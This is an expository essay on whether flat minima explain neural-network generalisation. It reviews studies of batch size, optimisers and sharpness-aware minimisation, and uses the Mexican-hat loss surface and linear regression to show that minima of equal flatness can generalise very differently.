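# Loss surfaces whose minima are all equally flat, and what they show about flatness as an explanation of generalisation

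## What is the claim that flat minima generalise better?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The training loss is the average error on those examples, and the test loss is the average error on new examples from the same source. A network generalises when its test loss is low too. Many researchers explain generalisation by the shape of the training loss around the point where training ends. On this view, a network at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, should have a lower test loss than one at a sharp minimum, where small changes raise it steeply.

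### Many ways to fit the same examples

Flatness is meant to explain why some weights that fit the training data perfectly predict new examples better than others. Fitting each training example exactly imposes roughly one equation on a model's weights, so a model with more weights than examples usually has infinitely many solutions. For example, a model with two weights might predict w1·x1 + w2·x2 and be trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 then has a training loss of zero. On a new example with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, the weights (1, 1) predict the target exactly, but (2, 0) give a squared error of 1 and (5, −3) give a squared error of 16.

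Weight settings that fit every training example exactly are called interpolating solutions. Large networks have so many of them that the networks can fit even random labels, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence of low test loss. Something else has to distinguish the solutions that generalise well from those that don't, and flatness is one candidate.

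### Three measures of sharpness

The loss surface is the training loss L plotted as a height over the space of all weight settings. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, gives the surface's curvature at each point. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum of L, no eigenvalue is negative, and a small shift of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr².

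For a worked case, take the bowl L = 3w1² + w2², whose minimum is at (0, 0). Its Hessian has the eigenvalues 6 and 2. Three measures of sharpness are in common use:

| Measure | Definition | Value for the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | sum of all eigenvalues | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Largest eigenvalue | curvature in the steepest direction | 6 |
| Worst loss within radius ρ | highest L(w + ε) over all shifts ε of length at most ρ, minus L(w) | 3ρ², or 0.03 for ρ = 0.1 |

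The trace tracks the average rise over random directions, which is 0.02 for shifts of length 0.1 in this bowl. The other two measures track the steepest direction, and for small ρ the worst rise is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. The measures can disagree. For example, the round bowl 2.5w1² + 2.5w2² has a trace of 10 and a largest eigenvalue of 5, so it is sharper than the first bowl by the trace but flatter by the other two measures. "Sharpness" means the trace unless stated otherwise.

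The loss surface around a trained network looks more like a valley than a bowl. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review measurements in which a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large and most are close to zero. They also review evidence that the minima form connected sets in networks with many more weights than examples. A "flat minimum" of such a network is usually a point on the valley floor where the walls slope gently.

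### The argument in two steps

Fan and colleagues split the argument into two hypotheses. First, gradient descent tends to reach flat minima, which fill a large volume of weight space. Second, minima whose weights can shift without much increase in training loss generalise better. Together they imply that training will tend to find solutions that generalise. If either is false, flatness may still correlate with good generalisation, but it doesn't explain it.

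The oldest argument that flat minima generalise is based on description length. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed it in the 1990s, first in a conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and then at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They fix a tolerable training error and ask how far all the weights can move at once before the error exceeds it. This defines a box around the minimum, with one tolerance per weight. A weight with tolerance Δ takes about −log₂ Δ bits to write down, so a tolerance of 0.1 needs about 3.3 bits and a tolerance of 0.001 about 10. A wide box therefore means a short description. By the principle of minimum description length, among models that fit the training data, those with short descriptions should overfit less and so do better on new data.

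Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of this bit count. It also requires that moving each weight by its own tolerance change the outputs by the same amount. This condition concerns equal flatness across the directions around one minimum, not equal flatness between two minima. In one experiment, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points. Because of the noise, any method would misclassify at least 9.27% of new points. Ordinary training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit, and flat-minimum search gave error rates 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

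This result clearly favours the algorithm, but it is harder to credit to flatness alone, because the method also switched off every hidden unit but one, and a network with one working unit is simple by almost any standard. The theory behind the method also assumes that every minimum of the training error lies close to a peak of the weight distribution that complete data would produce. This is a large assumption, and it takes for granted much of what one would like to explain about generalisation.

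A more visual argument is based on treating the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the bowl 3w1² + w2² is shifted by 0.1 along w1, the loss at the old minimum rises from 0 to 0.03. For a bowl a hundred times steeper, it rises to 3. The argument only works if the shift is about as large for sharp minima as for flat ones, and nothing in the training loss guarantees that. It also relies on the measured curvature, which one can often change by rewriting the weights without changing any prediction.

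### Why training might end at flat minima

The other half of the argument must explain why training would end at flat minima. One reason is that they take up more volume. A minimum twice as wide along every weight fills four times the area in a model with two weights. With 1,000 weights, the factor is 2 to the power 1,000, a number with 302 digits. Even a search that doesn't favour flatness would then find flat minima far more often, unless sharp ones outnumber them by a similar factor.

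Another reason is the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the step differs somewhat from what the full training set would give. This noise may push the weights out of a narrow basin and leave them in a wide one. The step size also matters, because gradient descent with a fixed step cannot settle where the curvature is too high for that step.

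*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) made the noise account famous. Practitioners had noticed that training with large batches, which makes the steps less noisy, often gave worse test results. The researchers trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data, five times each, until the training loss stopped improving. They used Adam, a relative of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, for both batch sizes. They measured sharpness by the highest loss in a small box around the solution, scaled as a percentage.

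| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
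| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

In every row, the large-batch solution is sharper and has lower test accuracy, though training accuracy is above 98% throughout. A second experiment also fits the noise account. The team saved the weights after each of 100 passes of small-batch training and started a large-batch run from each saved point. Runs started from the first few passes did no better than the original large-batch runs, but those started later ended at flatter minima with higher test accuracy, as if small-batch training had already reached the wide basin.

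The same results also give some reason for doubt. Sharpness rose by a factor of 167 on MNIST while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but on the shallow CIFAR-100 network it rose by a factor of 9 and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The tasks differ, which limits the comparison, but one clearly cannot predict the loss of accuracy from sharpness alone. A test in the appendix is stronger evidence. When Keskar and colleagues added rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images, large-batch training of the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26%, level with small-batch training on the same enlarged data at 89.82%. The accuracy gap had closed even though the large-batch minimum was still sharp, with a sharpness of 469.

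Later work also questioned whether batch size was the cause of the gap. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes results that trace the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training. It also describes results in which batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Grosse's university lecture *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites a broad 2018 comparison in which large batches never did harm, and which identified two frequent confounds. The first is training for a fixed number of passes through the data, which gives large batches fewer updates. Keskar and colleagues mostly avoided this by training until the loss stopped falling. The second is batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals and regularises more strongly when batches are small. All six of the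 networks Keskar and colleagues trained used it.

### SGD against Adam

Researchers have also used the two-step argument to explain differences between optimisers. Adam usually lowers the training loss faster than SGD, but SGD reaches better test accuracy on many image tasks. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2020) proposes an explanation based on how long each method stays in a basin. The paper models the gradient noise as heavy-tailed, meaning that most errors are small but occasionally one is very large, and derives the expected time until a large error moves the weights out of the basin.

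SGD leaves a given basin sooner than Adam does. Adam averages gradients over many steps, which smooths out the rare large jumps. It also rescales each weight's step, which evens out noise that would otherwise be strong in a few directions. An optimiser that leaves small basins quickly should end up in large ones more often, and Zhou and colleagues infer from this that SGD generalises better. In their experiments with fully connected networks, SGD was modestly more accurate than Adam, with 98.44% against 98.22% on MNIST and 55.98% against 54.29% on CIFAR-10.

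Zhou and colleagues use "flat" in a different sense. They call a minimum flat if its basin is large, roughly in volume, even if it is a lopsided valley that is steep in some directions. They include such valleys because SGD often ends in them and generalises well there, which the usual definition by curvature cannot explain. Their theorems concern only the escape times. They take the claim that large basins generalise better from earlier experiments, including Keskar's. They also acknowledge that Adam can do better than SGD on attention models, which include today's language models and whose gradients sometimes explode.

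Researchers still dispute whether SGD's noise favours low curvature at all. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) exactly solves a model in which minima of widely varying sharpness fit equally well. It finds that whether SGD favours flat or sharp minima depends on the data, specifically on how unevenly the label noise is spread across directions.

### Training for flatness on purpose

If flat minima generalise, one can try to aim for them directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known method, SAM. Instead of the training loss L(w), SAM minimises

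max L(w + ε) over all shifts ε of length at most ρ,

usually with a small penalty on the size of the weights. Keskar and colleagues had written down nearly the same objective four years earlier and dropped it because solving the inner maximisation at every step cost too much. Foret and colleagues replaced the maximisation with a single move. SAM computes the gradient, steps uphill along it by a distance ρ, computes the gradient again at that higher point, and then applies this second gradient to the original weights. In the bowl 3w1² + w2², starting from (1, 1) with ρ = 0.1, this makes the step about 9% longer in the steep direction and 3% longer in the shallow one.

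SAM's single uphill move only approximates the worst case. Even so, *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that, near a set of minima and when the step size and radius are small enough, SAM computed on the full training set lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. SAM also reduced test error in practice. On CIFAR-100, one standard network had 18.8% test error when trained with SGD and 16.5% with SAM, even though SGD was given twice as many passes through the data because each SAM step takes twice the computation.

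### Three readings of the claim

"Flat minima generalise better" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that flatness correlates with generalisation among the networks people actually train. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends this version. It grants that sharp minima that generalise can be constructed, but cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures in which sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. A few counterexamples are compatible with a correlation, but a correlation does not establish that flatness causes generalisation. Grosse warns that the Hessian is related to several other matrices, any of which might explain generalisation instead. One of them captures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the inputs.

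A much stronger reading is that every flattest minimum generalises, where a flattest minimum has the lowest sharpness of all interpolating solutions. A single flattest minimum with a high test loss would refute this reading.

The third, causal reading is that a training method generalises because it steers towards flat minima. This reading needs separate treatment because Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, find cases where some of the flattest networks fail on new data but methods that minimise sharpness still succeed. SAM's better test scores do not establish that flatness is the cause, because SAM changes the whole path of training as well as the sharpness of its endpoint. A cleaner test would hold sharpness constant and see whether training still finds solutions that generalise. On a loss surface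 whose minima are all equally flat, training cannot steer towards a flatter one, so if it still tends to end at minima that generalise, the cause must be something else.

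## How can every minimum of a loss surface be equally flat?

All the minima of a loss surface are equally flat if the surface looks the same from each of them. This happens in a circular valley around a symmetric bump, because turning the surface about its centre carries any minimum to any other and changes nothing else. The standard example is the Mexican-hat surface:

L(w) = (w1² + w2² − 1)²

The name comes from the sombrero. Physicists use the same shape to illustrate spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a ball on top of the bump must roll down in some direction even though the hat is the same in every direction. In a learning problem the direction can matter a lot, because different points of the valley can give different predictions. The calculations with this surface and its variants are original unless a source is cited, and most take only a few lines to check.

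### Curvature on the ring

The loss L = (r² − 1)² depends only on r = √(w1² + w2²), the distance of the weights from the origin. It is 1 at the origin, falls to 0 on the circle of radius 1, and rises again outside the circle, reaching 9 at r = 2. Every point on the circle is therefore a global minimum.

Differentiating once gives the gradient 4(r² − 1)w, which always points along the line through the origin. Differentiating again gives the Hessian

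4(r² − 1)I + 8wwᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and wwᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wi times wj. On the ring r² = 1, so only 8wwᵀ remains. Multiplying this matrix by w gives 8w, so the curvature is 8 in the direction straight across the valley. Multiplying it by a vector perpendicular to w gives zero, so the curvature along the valley is 0. The trace and the largest eigenvalue are both 8 at every minimum.

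The Hessian changes around the ring. At (1, 0) it has an 8 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. At (0.6, 0.8) its diagonal entries are 2.88 and 5.12, and both off-diagonal entries are 3.84. The eigenvalues are 8 and 0 at both points.

The highest loss within a distance ρ of a minimum is also the same for every minimum. A shift of length at most ρ moves a point on the ring to a distance between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ from the origin. Moving straight outwards raises the loss most, to ((1 + ρ)² − 1)² = (2ρ + ρ²)². For ρ = 0.1 this is 0.0441, slightly more than the 0.04 estimated from the curvature alone.

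### Why so many measures tie

Because the surface is symmetric, a very large class of measures, including ones more refined than these three, must have the same value at every minimum. These are the rotation-invariant measures, whose value stays the same when the surface and the point are rotated together. For any two minima p and q on the ring, there is a rotation about the centre that carries p to q. This rotation moves the point from p to q but leaves the surface unchanged, so a rotation-invariant measure must have the same value at both.

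The proof assumes nothing about L except that it depends only on the distance from the origin. It doesn't involve curvature or require small shifts, and it works just as well with a million weights, where the minima form a sphere instead of a ring. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, proves a version for one family of flatness measures. If a group of rotations or reflections leaves a function unchanged, then the largest change in the function within any radius r of a point is the same for all points that the group connects.

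Josz also gives an example that shows why it helps for the whole surface to be symmetric, not only the Hessian. All the points (w1, 0) are minima of w2² + w1²w2⁴, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at each of them. But the highest loss within a radius of 0.5 is 0.25 around the origin and at least 0.5 around (2, 0), because the second term adds to the rise there. Josz shows that gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges to the origin, the flattest minimum. On the Mexican-hat surface, the minima do not differ in flatness at any order.

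The minima are also equally flat when flatness is measured by volume. Fan and colleagues use the volume of the region around a minimum where the training loss stays low. Here the loss is below a threshold ε (for ε less than 1) when r² is within √ε of 1. This region is a band around the ring with an area of 2π√ε, or about 0.63 for ε = 0.01, and all the minima share it. If we count only the part of the band visible in a straight line from each minimum, that part rotates with the minimum but its area stays the same.

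Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, uses a subtler quantity, the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks as the threshold falls. Since the area is proportional to ε to the power ½, the coefficient is ½ near every point of the ring. The forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that practical estimates of this coefficient mostly do not measure the local geometry they are supposed to, except in highly symmetric linear models, shallow quadratic models, and models with around 20 weights or fewer. The ring belongs to a quadratic model with two weights, so the measure should work here, but it still does not distinguish one minimum from another.

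One can also look at how the valley itself bends, instead of how steep its walls are. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) does this in a toy calculation. It shifts a curve of minima a fixed distance in all directions and calculates the average distance from an old minimum to the new curve. This average depends on how sharply the curve bends at that minimum. One of the curves in the calculation is a circle, which bends equally everywhere, so the average is the same for every point on it.

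Some flatness measures depend on the directions of the weight axes, so they can differ around the ring. Keskar and colleagues, for example, used the highest loss in a small box around the minimum. If the box extends 0.1 in each direction along both axes, the highest loss is 0.048 around (1, 0) and 0.092 around the diagonal point (0.707, 0.707), where a corner of the box lies further from the ring. Adaptive sharpness also depends on the axes, because it scales the allowed shift of each weight by the weight's size. Whether these differences relate to generalisation depends on what the weights do in a model, so we need a learning problem.

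### A model with this loss surface

Consider a model with two inputs and two weights,

f(x) = w1²x1 + w2²x2.

The model is close to the simplest possible two-layer network. It multiplies each input by that input's own weight twice, then adds the results. The training set has one example, with inputs (1, 1) and label 1. The model's prediction is w1² + w2², so its squared error is (w1² + w2² − 1)², the Mexican-hat surface. The ring of minima, where w1² + w2² = 1, is the set of all weights that fit this example exactly.

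The minimum at angle θ has the weights (cos θ, sin θ), and its predictions are cos²θ · x1 + sin²θ · x2. This is a weighted average of the two inputs, and the training example does not determine how much each contributes. Flipping the sign of a weight does not change the function, so the quarter of the ring from (1, 0) to (0, 1) contains every function once. The forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* uses the term "behavior manifold" for a set like this, whose members behave identically on the training set but not on all inputs.

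Suppose that the true rule is y = x1, which agrees with the training label. Suppose also that the new inputs have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The model's error on a new input is then sin²θ · (x2 − x1). The average of (x2 − x1)² is 2, so the test loss is

2 sin⁴θ.

The test loss is 0 at (1, 0), where the model has learned the rule exactly, and 2 at (0, 1), where it predicts x2 and ignores x1. The minimum at (0, 1) has zero training loss and no interpolating solution is flatter, yet its test loss is twice the loss of 1 that a model would get by always predicting zero. This refutes the claim that every flattest minimum generalises.

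The example also shows that the test loss need not be a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Over the whole space of weights, the test loss here is (w1² − 1)² + w2⁴, which has only two minima, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The minima of the training loss form a ring, and shifting a ring cannot turn it into two isolated points.

Equal flatness doesn't count against flatness as an explanation of generalisation when the minima all compute the same function. Kamber and Parhi (2026) give an example in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. In their simplest case, the model multiplies several weights together to approximate a target number m, with a penalty on the size of the weights. They prove that for all but two values of m, every minimiser has the same product and the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the global minima are "equally flat almost always".

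A case with two weights, m = 1 and the loss (1 − w1w2)² + 0.1(w1² + w2²) shows why. Without the penalty, every pair of weights with product 1 is a minimum. These minima are not equally flat, since the trace of the Hessian is 4 at (1, 1) but about 50 at (5, 0.2). With the penalty, only (0.949, 0.949) and (−0.949, −0.949) remain, both with the eigenvalues 3.6 and 0.4. Flipping both signs turns one into the other and leaves the loss unchanged, so the earlier symmetry argument applies, with a reflection through the origin instead of a rotation. But these two minima make the same predictions, so they do not differ in generalisation and there is no reason to rank them by flatness. On the Mexican-hat surface, the symmetry connects minima with different predictions.

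The minima can remain equally flat with more than one training example. Suppose the model is w1²x1 + w2²x2 + w3²x3 + w4²x4, the true rule is y = (x1 + x3)/2, and the training inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), with label 1, and (1, 1, −1, −1), with label 0. A perfect fit requires w1² + w2² = ½ and w3² + w4² = ½, so the minima form one ring for the first pair of weights and another for the second. At each of these minima, the Hessian of the average training loss has eigenvalues 4, 4, 0 and 0. The test loss still ranges from 0, when only w1 and w3 are nonzero, to 1, when only w2 and w4 are, compared with ½ for always predicting zero. Enough varied examples would determine the weights and remove the rings, but then there would be no choice among interpolating solutions to explain.

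### The same training data under two truths

Go back to the two-weight model, and suppose that the true rule is y = (x1 + x2)/2, the average of the inputs. The training example is still correct, because the average of 1 and 1 is 1, so the training loss is the same at every setting of the weights. The test loss changes. The model's error on a new input is now (cos²θ − ½)(x1 − x2), which gives a test loss of

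2(cos²θ − ½)².

This is zero at the diagonal point and reaches its maximum of 0.5 on the axes. The table compares five minima and includes the highest loss in a square box because that measure does vary around the ring.

| Minimum | Trace of the Hessian | Highest loss in a box of ±0.1 | Test loss if y = x1 | Test loss if y = (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.949, 0.316) | 8 | 0.075 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
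| (0.8, 0.6) | 8 | 0.090 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 8 | 0.092 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 8 | 0.048 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

From (1, 0) to the diagonal, the ranking of the minima under one rule is the reverse of their ranking under the other. The box measure doesn't help, because it is lowest at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the best and worst minima, respectively, when y = x1, and they tie for worst when y is the average of the inputs.

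No other score computed from the training surface, however complicated, could replace the box measure and rank the minima correctly under both rules. The surface is the same under the two rules, so each minimum gets the same score under both. But (1, 0) is better than the diagonal point under one rule and worse under the other, so any such score must rank this pair wrongly, or fail to rank it, under at least one rule.

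This objection applies equally to the size of the weights, the volume of the basin, the simplicity of the learned function, and any other quantity that depends only on the model and its training data. Data alone never determine how to predict unseen cases, so every successful learning method relies on some assumption about which rules are likely. The two rules therefore do not reveal a problem specific to flatness. A defender of flat minima can reply that the rules behind real images and text are not arbitrary, and that flatness happens to suit them. That may be true, but then the explanation of generalisation has to include a claim about the data that cannot be derived from the shape of the training loss.

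Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) draw a related conclusion from their experiments in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, that sharpness should be interpreted relative to the function a model is learning. The tie on the ring is a more specific problem for flatness than the two rules are. The box measure ranks the minima, and that ranking could be right for some family of rules. But the trace is the same at every minimum on the ring, so it can't explain why one has a lower test loss than another, whatever we assume about the data.

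### Two optimisers from one starting point

The point on the ring where training ends still depends on the optimiser and the starting weights. For example, two simple optimisers started from (0.3, 0.1) end at different points.

The gradient is 4(r² − 1)w, and each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it from w. Inside the ring, the gradient is a negative multiple of w, so each step lengthens w without changing its direction. With a step size of 0.05, the first step leads to (0.354, 0.118), where the first weight is still three times the second. The weights keep this ratio and reach the ring near (0.949, 0.316).

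Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. It is a simple stand-in for Adam, whose rescaling also makes the steps more equal, though Adam's path would differ in detail. Both gradient entries are negative inside the ring, so sign descent increases both weights. After 50 steps of 0.01, each weight has increased by 0.5, and the weights are at (0.8, 0.6), where the loss is exactly zero.

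| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (0.949, 0.316) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 8 | 8 |
| Test loss if y = x1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Test loss if y = (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Gradient descent's test loss is about 13 times lower than the adaptive method's when the rule is y = x1, and about 8 times higher under the other rule. Flatness cannot explain these differences on the ring, because both methods end at minima of the same sharpness. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) notes that researchers often use sharpness and the Hessian's eigenvalues to explain such differences between optimisers. An experimenter who knew only about problems of the y = x1 type could easily conclude that gradient descent generalises better than adaptive methods, and might try to explain this by the flatness of its solutions.

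A better explanation is that the two methods measure the length of a step differently. Both go downhill as steeply as they can for a step of a given length. Gradient descent uses the ordinary straight-line length, while sign descent counts only the largest change in any single weight, so the other weights can move just as far without making the step longer. In the experiments of *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), neural networks reached zero training error without any explicit regularisation and still ended at solutions of low complexity, although most of the available global minima would have overfitted badly. The paper concludes that different optimisation methods should bring different implicit regularisation, depending on how they measure distance in weight space. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025)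 proposes choosing optimisers for properties of the solutions they lead to, such as sparsity, as well as for test accuracy.

The starting point matters as much as the method. Gradient descent started from (0.1, 0.3) instead of (0.3, 0.1) ends near (0.316, 0.949), and its test loss under y = x1 is 1.62 instead of 0.02. Averaged over all starting directions, its test loss would be 0.75 under y = x1 and 0.25 if y is the average of the inputs. Both averages are the same as for a minimum picked at random on the ring. The example therefore shows only that training can reach good or bad minima for reasons unrelated to their flatness, and is not evidence that gradient descent generalises well.

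Two of the usual mechanisms for reaching flat minima, step size and SAM, also make no difference on this surface. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2 divided by the step size. The curvature across the valley is 8 everywhere, so gradient descent can settle at any point of the ring if the step size is below 0.25, and at none if it is above. SAM moves uphill along the gradient and then computes a second gradient at the higher point. Both gradients point along the line through the origin, so from (0.3, 0.1) with a radius of 0.1, SAM stays on the same line as gradient descent and ends at the same minimum or hovers around it. Noise could still push the weights along the valley over long periods of training.

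Something similar may happen in small neural networks. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) studies networks with one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. These networks have both global minima and spurious minima, where training can get stuck at a higher loss. For a network with k inputs and k units, all but roughly k of the Hessian's k² eigenvalues are the same at the spurious minima as at the global minima, up to a difference that shrinks like 1/√k. For one family of spurious minima, the remaining eigenvalues agree as well. The follow-up *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) concludes from this that no notion of flatness based only on the Hessian's eigenvalues can separate the good minima from the bad ones.

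Yet SGD rarely ends in that family of spurious minima when it starts from a standard random initialisation. The 2020 paper attributes this to a bias of the initialisation, and says the reasons for it are not yet understood. The analogy with the ring is imperfect, because the minima are only approximately equally flat and training loss alone distinguishes the spurious ones, which have a higher loss. Still, this is fairly good evidence that training can avoid bad minima that are no sharper than the good ones, in a model that wasn't designed to show it.

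### A slightly stretched ring

The exact tie on the Mexican-hat surface depends on a perfectly round valley. If the training input is (a1, a2) instead of (1, 1) and the label is still 1, the loss becomes

(a1w1² + a2w2² − 1)²,

and for positive a1 and a2 the minima form an ellipse. The trace of the Hessian at a minimum is 8(a1²w1² + a2²w2²). On the first axis, w1² = 1/a1 and w2 = 0, so the trace is 8a1. On the second axis it is 8a2, and between the axes it takes values between these two. The tie holds only if a1 = a2.

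A very small change to the training input is enough to make one minimum the flattest, and that minimum may generalise badly. Let the true rule be y = x1 and the training input be (1, 0.99), so that the label is 1 as before. The trace is 8 at (1, 0), which matches the rule exactly, and 7.92 at (0, 1.005), which has a test loss of 2.02. The flattest minimum is now the worst interpolating solution. If the training input is (1, 1.01) instead, the trace at the minimum on the second axis rises to 8.08, and the flattest minimum is the perfect solution (1, 0). Changing the second input by 2% on a single example therefore moves the flattest minimum from the worst interpolating solution to the best, even though that input has no effect on y under this rule.

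Josz treats the general case of any number of weights. A global minimum of (a1w1² + ... + anwn² − 1)² is flat exactly when it uses only the weights with the smallest positive coefficient and sets the others with nonzero coefficients to zero. In the learning problem, the flattest solutions therefore rely entirely on whichever input happened to be smallest in the training example. This helps if the smallest input is the one that matters and hurts otherwise. Several minima can still tie for flattest when the coefficients are not all equal. With coefficients (1, 1, 2), the minima form a sphere squashed along the third axis, and the flattest ones are the circle on it where w3 = 0. The points on this circle are all equally flat but divide the prediction between x1 and x2 in different ways.

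This fragility means that we should not expect exact ties in networks with arbitrary data. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a comparable effect at a single minimum. When a three-layer ReLU network trained to separate two clusters of points has no bias terms in its last layer, all the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian come in equal pairs. Restoring the bias terms breaks the symmetry and splits two of the pairs, while the many zero eigenvalues remain. These ties are between directions at one minimum rather than between different minima, but they too depend on a symmetry that ordinary networks have only approximately.

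However, a near-tie causes much the same trouble for the flatness explanation. On the ring with the training input (1, 0.99), the sharpness varies by 1% while the test loss varies from 0 to 2.02, so a very small difference in sharpness would have to explain a very large difference in generalisation. Gradient descent also does not move towards the new flattest minimum, at (0, 1.005). With small steps from (0.3, 0.1), it ends near (0.950, 0.313) with a test loss of 0.019, almost where it ended on the round ring. The argument is weaker for noisy training, which might drift along the valley for long enough to respond to a 1% difference in sharpness. Some ties hold whatever the training inputs are. In linear regression, for example, the valley is straight and has the same curvature all the way along.

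## Do ordinary models have equally flat minima?

In linear regression with the squared loss, all minima are equally flat, whatever the training data. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and the training loss is the average of (prediction − label)². Differentiating twice gives the Hessian

2 × the average of xxᵀ over the training examples,

where x is the vector of an example's inputs. The weights do not appear in this formula, so the curvature is the same at every point of the loss surface, including every interpolating solution. The labels do not appear either. A regression with enough weights to fit any labels therefore has exactly the same sharpness after fitting random labels as after fitting the true ones.

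This also covers models that are linear in their weights but not in the raw data. Their inputs can be powers of a measurement, as in fitting a polynomial, or any other fixed functions of the data.

### A straight valley

The earlier model has two weights and one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Its loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)², and the interpolating solutions are the points (1 + t, 1 − t) for any number t. Every entry of the Hessian is 2, so the eigenvalues are 4 across this line of solutions and 0 along it.

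Sliding the surface along the valley leaves it unchanged, so it has the same shape around every solution. Sliding also keeps the weight axes pointing the same way, so even the box measure, which varied around the Mexican-hat ring, is constant here. For a box of ±0.1, it is 0.04 at every solution. Measures that depend on the size of the weights, such as adaptive sharpness, can still differ between solutions.

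Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and new inputs are again uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The error on a new input is t(x1 − x2), so the test loss is 2t². This is 0 at (1, 1), 2 at (2, 0) and 32 at (5, −3). A model that always predicts zero has a test loss of 2. The trace of the Hessian is 4 at all three solutions. Because the valley never ends, the test loss at one of the flattest minima can be arbitrarily large.

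Gradient descent still picks out one solution for each starting point. The gradient is 2(w1 + w2 − 2) times (1, 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference fixed. Training from (a, b) therefore ends at t = (a − b)/2. Starting at (3, 0) leads to (2.5, −0.5), with a test loss of 4.5, and starting at (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), with a test loss of 0. The squared length of (1 + t, 1 − t) is 2 + 2t², so starting at zero leads to the solution with the smallest norm. That solution has a low test loss partly by luck. If the true weights were (2, 0), training from zero would end at the same point, but the test loss would be 2.

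The noise in SGD cannot move the weights along the valley. The gradient for one example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so every SGD step is a combination of input vectors, whichever examples the batch contains. Any move along the valley floor must be at right angles to all of these vectors, since otherwise some training prediction would change. In the example, SGD can move only along (1, 1), so it never changes t, which varies only along (1, −1). SAM has the same limitation, because both of its gradients are combinations of input vectors.

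*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general result that when gradient descent or SGD fits a linear regression exactly, it ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. Step size and batch size don't affect which solution it reaches, and neither does momentum if training starts at zero.

### The ring as a straight valley

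The Mexican-hat surface is the loss of a linear regression whose coefficients are written as squares. Its model is w1²x1 + w2²x2, and with p1 = w1² and p2 = w2² this becomes p1x1 + p2x2. The loss (w1² + w2² − 1)² becomes (p1 + p2 − 1)², whose minima lie on a straight line. Because squares cannot be negative, the ring of minima in w covers only the part of this line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The trace of the Hessian at every minimum is 8 in terms of w and 4 in terms of p.

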